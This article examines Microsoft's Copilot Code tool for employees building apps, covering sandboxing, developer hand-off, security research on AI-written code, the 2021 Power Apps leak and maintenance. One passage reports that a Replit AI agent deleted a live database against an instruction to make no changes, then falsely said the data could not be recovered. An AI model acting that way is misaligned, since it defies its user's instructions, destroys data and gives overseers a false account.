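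In the preview for individuals, Code's sandbox limits access to files and the network, much as GitHub's does, so Microsoft may use MXC there too. The web version probably needs something else, because if its commands run on Microsoft's computers, controls on the user's laptop can't contain them.

### Handing a Code project to developers

Microsoft doesn't expect Code to replace GitHub Copilot. Spataro wrote in September that he expects professional developers to keep using GitHub Copilot for everyday programming, and he promised them "more connectivity into the Copilot platform". He didn't explain what that connectivity would involve, but the October post describes one example. A Code user can link a project to a GitHub repository and open a draft pull request.

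Suppose the company wants to use the conference tracker for forty events a year, and the manager sends it to the IT department this way. A developer could open the project in GitHub Copilot and ask it to explain how the tracker decides which jobs are late. The developer would then write tests, starting with the manager's earlier checks. For example, "mark the job as done and the reminders should stop" describes a test that a computer can run after every change.

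The code may show the developer that a job without a signed contract counts as blocked, but not that the team agreed this in a chat in March. Without that explanation, the developer might think the rule is a mistake and remove it. The manager should therefore send a short description of the rules and the reasons for them, and say where the list of jobs is. The developer also has to check which connections the tracker depends on, because a copy running outside Microsoft's hosting service might not be able to read the schedule.

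Copilot Managed Runtime also hosts apps from GitHub Copilot, so the developers may be able to improve the tracker's code without moving the app. Microsoft doesn't explain in its October post whether colleagues could keep the same link and list of jobs.

It also doesn't say how the manager and the developers would share the work afterwards. Microsoft lets people connect a Code project to an existing repository, so the manager might be able to keep making changes in Code and send each one as a draft pull request for a developer to review. But if the manager can still publish directly from Code, they could accidentally replace the developers' work, so their company will need a rule about who may release a new version.

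## Can any employee now build an application?

In early December 2026, most employees can't build an application with Code, because they can't get access to it. Those with access can probably make a small working tool without programming. It is less certain that the tool will be correct and safe to share, or that anyone will be able to maintain it.

### Where the claim comes from

The broadest press claims about employees building apps were about App Builder and came a year before Code. In October 2025 VentureBeat wrote that Copilot's new tools let employees build applications with "no coding required", and one of its headings was about what happens when "every employee can build apps without IT approval". The Letter Two described the tools as being for all workers, not just power users. Lamanna encouraged such readings by calling Copilot "a tool for literally every office worker" and saying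 that all of them would be creating apps in the future.

Reporters were more careful when Microsoft announced Code. *Microsoft overhauls Copilot with new coding, document editing features* (Deutscher, 2026) said "nontechnical workers" could create "simple apps", such as a dashboard of store sales. Lacsina wrote in *Microsoft overhauls Copilot* that Microsoft designed Code to let "more people" build software with AI's help. An AFP story in Pakistan's *Express Tribune* referred only to "users", and Constantin referred only to "people". The blogger Quickenden (2026) used the boldest wording, promising "no coding experience required" in *Code in Microsoft 365 Copilot is here*.

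Microsoft made broader claims about who can build with Code than most of these reporters did. In his launch post, which Gibson reprints, Spataro wrote that "anyone can create" solutions with it, and Microsoft's October post had the subtitle "Make the power of coding accessible to everyone". But Spataro was more modest about what people would create, describing "small, purpose-built solutions". Reports that shorten this phrase to "apps" lose that limit, because the word covers the website that sells the conference tickets as well as the conference tracker, and only the tracker fits Spataro's description.

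Both Microsoft executives also implied that building takes some skill. Spataro wrote about "learning to build" these tools. Lamanna told VentureBeat that people would one day list App Builder on their résumés, as they once listed pivot tables, Excel's feature for summarising data. Pivot tables were worth listing because many people never learned to use them, even though everyone with Excel had them.

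### The case for the claim

González Martín made a working web app with Code, and in describing it on Pasión por la tecnología, he doesn't mention writing any of the program himself. He regularly writes about Microsoft technology, so his success is better evidence of what the product can do than of how a beginner would do with it.

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton* (Emma Wiles and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at Boston Consulting Group that gives better evidence about beginners. About 480 consultants tried tasks that data scientists normally do, such as writing a Python program to clean and combine two sets of data. Consultants with ChatGPT reached 86% of the score of the firm's own data scientists, 49 percentage points more than consultants without it. People who had never programmed did almost as well as the rest.

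A script that cleans data is simpler than an app that several people use every day, and it was easy for the researchers to check. But the consultants used a 2024 model, and AI has since become far better at programming. Professional developers now rely on it for much of their work. Code also handles tasks that used to stop beginners even after an AI model had written their program, such as finding a server and setting up sign-in.

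Microsoft argues, with good reason, that office workers should be able to build their own tools because the people closest to a problem often know what would fix it. The manager already knows what counts as a late job in the conference tracker, while a developer building it would first have to learn this from the manager and could misunderstand.

Few companies would pay a developer to build a tracker for six people, so the alternative to a homemade app is often a spreadsheet. The fairest comparison for a small app built with Code is therefore the spreadsheet it replaces. Raymond Panko, a researcher at the University of Hawaii, collected audits of spreadsheets that organisations were using, and about nine in ten contained errors. An app from Code may contain errors too.

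### Access depends on the employer

Limited access is the main reason to doubt that any employee can now build an application. At work, Code still requires a paid Copilot licence and membership in Frontier, and the IT department must have switched it on. Only about 7% of Microsoft 365's commercial seats have the licence.

App Builder wasn't open to every employee either. Microsoft offered it only in English and only in the United States.

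Someone without Code might still be able to build an app at work with GitHub Copilot's desktop app or another company's tool. But employers can forbid these tools, and often have good reasons to keep company data out of them. It is therefore more accurate to say that any employee can build an application if their employer agrees.

This part of the claim could become mostly true quite quickly if Microsoft dropped both the Frontier and the licence requirements.

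### What beginners do when they build with AI

Research on people building whole apps with AI is thinner than the consulting experiment, and none of the studies described here tested Code.

In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025), Francis Geng and colleagues watched students from an introductory programming class and an advanced software engineering class build a web application with Replit, a service that makes apps from a conversation. Both groups used most of their interactions to test the app or try to fix it, and rarely looked at the code. The advanced students were much more likely to give the AI useful details about the features they wanted and the existing program.

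Even the beginners in that study had some training, so an office worker might find the task harder. The study examined how the students worked and doesn't report a success rate for their apps. Copilot's clarifying questions and its search of the user's work for missing requirements are meant to supply what the beginners left out of their requests. If this works well, an office worker using Code could do better than a beginner using Replit.

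For *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), Ahmed Fawzy, Amjed Tahir and Kelly Blincoe collected 518 first-hand accounts of projects built with AI from 101 online sources. Many people described quick and exciting success, but most thought the resulting code was flawed. They often skipped testing, or asked the AI to check its own work. The researchers were especially worried about people who can build a product but can't fix it when something goes wrong.

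These accounts come from people who chose to write about the experience, some of them professional programmers, so they don't show what share of a company's staff would succeed. They do suggest that people are less inclined to test an application when its first version is convincing, which is a problem for a manager whose tracker will email the whole team.

Microsoft (2025) said people could create and deploy apps "in minutes" with App Builder. That may well be true of the first version, but in the student study, most interactions came after the AI had produced something to test.

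### Working code can be insecure

A program can do everything its maker asked for and still let the wrong person see or change something. For example, an employee might use Code to make an app for expense claims, in which each claim opens at its own web address. If the address of the employee's latest claim ends in 17, and changing that to 18 shows a colleague's claim, the app has a security flaw. The form and the totals would still work correctly, and the maker would probably never try changing the address.

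The SusVibes benchmark, which Songwen Zhao and colleagues published in December 2025 in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, measures this difference. It has 200 requests for new features in open-source programs. The researchers chose requests that human programmers had first implemented insecurely. An AI agent receives the program and the request and writes the feature. One group of tests checks whether the feature works, and another checks whether it avoids the security flaw.

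A widely used agent running Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a working feature for about 122 of the 200 requests (61%), but only 21 of the 200 solutions (10.5%) were also secure. More than four in five working features therefore had a security flaw. Adding warnings about possible vulnerabilities to the request didn't solve the problem.

Veracode, which sells security testing, gave 80 programming tasks to more than 100 AI models for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* and found security flaws in 45% of the results. As with SusVibes, a known kind of mistake was possible in each task.

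These figures exaggerate how often ordinary code is insecure because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They are also out of date, because Anthropic has replaced Claude 4 Sonnet several times since releasing it in May 2025. Newer models program much better and may write safer code too, so 10.5% would be a poor estimate for an app that Code builds today. The method of testing still applies. Even with a better model, a manager who tries the buttons in a preview is running only the first kind of test.

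An internal app is also harder to attack than a public website, because an attacker first needs a work account. That requirement doesn't stop a curious colleague or someone who has stolen an employee's password.

### What one wrong setting exposed in 2021

Some of the worst leaks from easily built apps were not caused by bad code. In August 2021 the security company UpGuard reported that 47 organisations had exposed 38 million records through Power Apps portals, a Microsoft product for making websites with little programming. The organisations included American Airlines, Ford, the Maryland Department of Health and Microsoft itself. The exposed data included Covid-19 vaccination appointments, contact-tracing records and Social Security numbers.

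The leak came through an optional *data feed*, a web address from which other programs could read the records an organisation kept in a Microsoft database table. The organisation displayed some of those records on its portal. A separate setting, table permissions, controlled who could read what. If nobody turned it on, anyone who found the feed's address could read the records without signing in. A health department's appointment page could look normal to visitors while the full list of appointments was open to the internet.

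UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft in June 2021. Microsoft closed the case within days because the product was working as designed, and its documentation did explain the setting. Microsoft later released a tool for finding exposed lists and began turning on table permissions by default. The new default protected people who had never heard of the setting, which the warning in the documentation had not done.

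The episode is a warning about relying on the host, because the records were in Microsoft's cloud, behind Microsoft's security, and the servers worked exactly as configured. Many of the organisations had professional IT departments, so it isn't evidence that amateurs are unusually careless.

A similar problem appeared in 2025 in apps made with AI. Matt Palmer, who worked at Replit, examined 1,645 web apps made with Lovable, a competing service. In 170 of them, about 10%, strangers could see information such as names, email addresses and financial details because the rules about which database rows each visitor could read were missing or faulty. Replit had a commercial interest in the result, but the flaw was real and other people could check it.

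An app on Copilot Managed Runtime has an important advantage over both of these because employees must sign in with a work account. A forgotten setting therefore shouldn't expose the conference tracker to the whole internet, but could still expose it to everyone in the company, including people who shouldn't see what each supplier charges.

### What Microsoft's safeguards cover

Microsoft addresses these dangers mainly through the sandbox, hosting inside the employer's tenant and administrator controls. The table shows what each could do for an app made in Code.

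| What goes wrong | Microsoft's answer | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The generated program tries to delete files it has nothing to do with | The sandbox limits what it can reach | It damages files that it has permission to change |
| A stranger finds the app's address | Employees sign in with work accounts | A colleague who shouldn't have the link opens it |
| The app sends company data to an outside service | Administrators decide which connectors people may use | The app sends the wrong data through a permitted connector |
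| A flaw lets one employee open another's records | Administrators can block the app | Nobody notices the flaw, so nobody blocks the app |
| The app uses a wrong formula | None of the three | People act on the wrong figure |
| The maker leaves the company | Administrators can see that the app exists | Nobody else knows why its rules are the way they are |

These safeguards are strongest against dangers that are the same for every company, such as an app being open to the internet. Microsoft can't decide which colleagues should see a budget, because that depends on the company. Microsoft says in its October post that apps inherit the controls an organisation has already configured, so if the permissions on the budget file are too broad, the app inherits those too.

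A wrong formula is the hardest problem for Microsoft to solve from outside. Suppose the manager asks Code to total the cost of the conference. The hall costs $10,000, the catering $4,000 and the badges $1,000, so the tracker shows $15,000. But the suppliers' quotes left out a 20% tax, so the real bill is $18,000. The team finds out it is $3,000 short when the invoices arrive.

Every safeguard could work perfectly and the tracker would still always show the wrong total. The program would stay inside its sandbox, only the right six people would sign in and the data would never leave the tenant. In Deutscher, David Blyth, who manages the hosting service at Microsoft, says that organisations can monitor how people use the apps and "app health". The tracker would presumably count as healthy, because it opens quickly and never crashes.

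The manager could find the mistake only by comparing the total with something outside the app. One way is to enter the original quotes from an old conference and check whether the tracker's total matches what the company paid. This requires no programming, but someone has to suspect that the total might be wrong, and a neat dashboard doesn't encourage that suspicion.

### Where Lamanna wanted developers involved

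In October 2025 Lamanna told VentureBeat that "anything that leaves the boundaries of your company warrants developer involvement". He gave the examples of an agent on a company's website and an app that deals directly with customers, and explained that "you don't want people getting refunds they shouldn't".

He was much more relaxed about internal tools. He thought an app that three colleagues use to do their jobs wasn't worth inspecting, but that an IT department should pay attention to one that 2,000 people end up using. He said some of Microsoft's customers let employees make as many apps as they like and then bring the best ones under the IT department's control.

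Lamanna was talking about App Builder, but his rule is a sensible starting point for Code. Under it, professional developers would review the ticket website but not the conference tracker. This also saves their time for the apps that need it, since no company has enough developers to review every team's to-do list.

The weakness is that a mistake in an internal app can still cost the company money. Three people in a personnel department might use an app to calculate bonuses for 2,000 employees. Under Lamanna's criteria, the app is internal and has too few users to be worth inspecting. But if its formula leaves out part-time staff, hundreds of people could get the wrong bonus.

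Microsoft's own examples for Code include tools of this kind. One is a calculator that works out the value of a deal, and the longest example is a simulation that helps a business leader decide where to invest. Both are internal, but a salesperson could offer a customer a price based on the calculator, and the leader could spend a large budget in the wrong country because of the simulation. Microsoft writes that the leader can build the simulation "without a development budget or engineering experts".

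A manager can judge how much checking an app needs by asking what would happen if it were wrong for a month before anyone noticed. A faulty reminder about name badges would cause some annoyance. If the mistake could affect someone's pay, a customer's bill or a large investment, a second person should check the rules and a developer should check the code, even if few people use the app.

It isn't clear whether Microsoft still sets the same limit as Lamanna did. In September 2026 Pearl told Herrera that people could use the new Copilot to "build software for internal and external use cases". Pearl was describing the whole app in one sentence and didn't say who would do the external work, so the policy may not have changed. In its October post, Microsoft mentions only sharing apps within the organisation.

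### Who can maintain the app

In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, consultants who had completed the programming task with ChatGPT did no better on later questions about programming than those who had worked without it. They had produced good work without learning how to do it alone. An employee who builds a tracker with Code may have similar trouble maintaining it, able to get a new version from Copilot but unable to judge why the old one failed.

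For many faults this won't matter. If the tracker stops reading the schedule because somebody renamed a column, the manager can describe the problem and Copilot may well fix it in a minute. AI has made applications easier to repair as well as to build, which is an improvement on an old spreadsheet whose formulas only a former employee understood.

Letting an AI agent fix other faults unsupervised is dangerous. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor building an app with Replit, instructed its AI agent to make no more changes. The agent deleted the app's live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, then incorrectly reported that the data could not be recovered. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones.

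A beginner might not know to ask for test data to be kept separate from live data. Replit's change, like Microsoft's change to table permissions, built in a precaution that an expert would take. It is still unclear whether Code keeps the two kinds of data separate.

Maintenance also gets harder as the number of apps grows. In Reworked's *Microsoft 365 Copilot App Builder, a no code AI app builder*, Dan Andrew, head of security at the security company Intruder, warns that faster development leads to more shadow IT (systems that an IT department doesn't know about or manage). He is less worried about Copilot's access to company data than about people losing track of what happens to the data when they no longer write the code.

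Microsoft's list of published apps should help with the first problem, since an IT department can't look after apps it doesn't know about. But the department would still need to understand and check each one. With 1,000 apps, even one hour per app each year would take one person about six months of full-time work.

Developers can take over an app that has become important. Deutscher gives the example of an engineer who connects a colleague's app to an outside service. This is sensible for companies that have developers, but a small firm without any would have to hire one or keep its apps simple.

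Lamanna expects some of this expertise to remain necessary. According to TecStudio's *Chefe do Copilot diz que linguagem natural pode substituir linhas de código* (2026), he predicted in late November that AI would turn descriptions in ordinary language into code, but said that architecture, the plan for how the parts of a system fit together, would still be essential. For the conference tracker, architecture includes where the list of jobs is stored and which other systems depend on it. Copilot makes many of these choices for the manager, who may not realize it until the team wants to use the same app for forty conferences.
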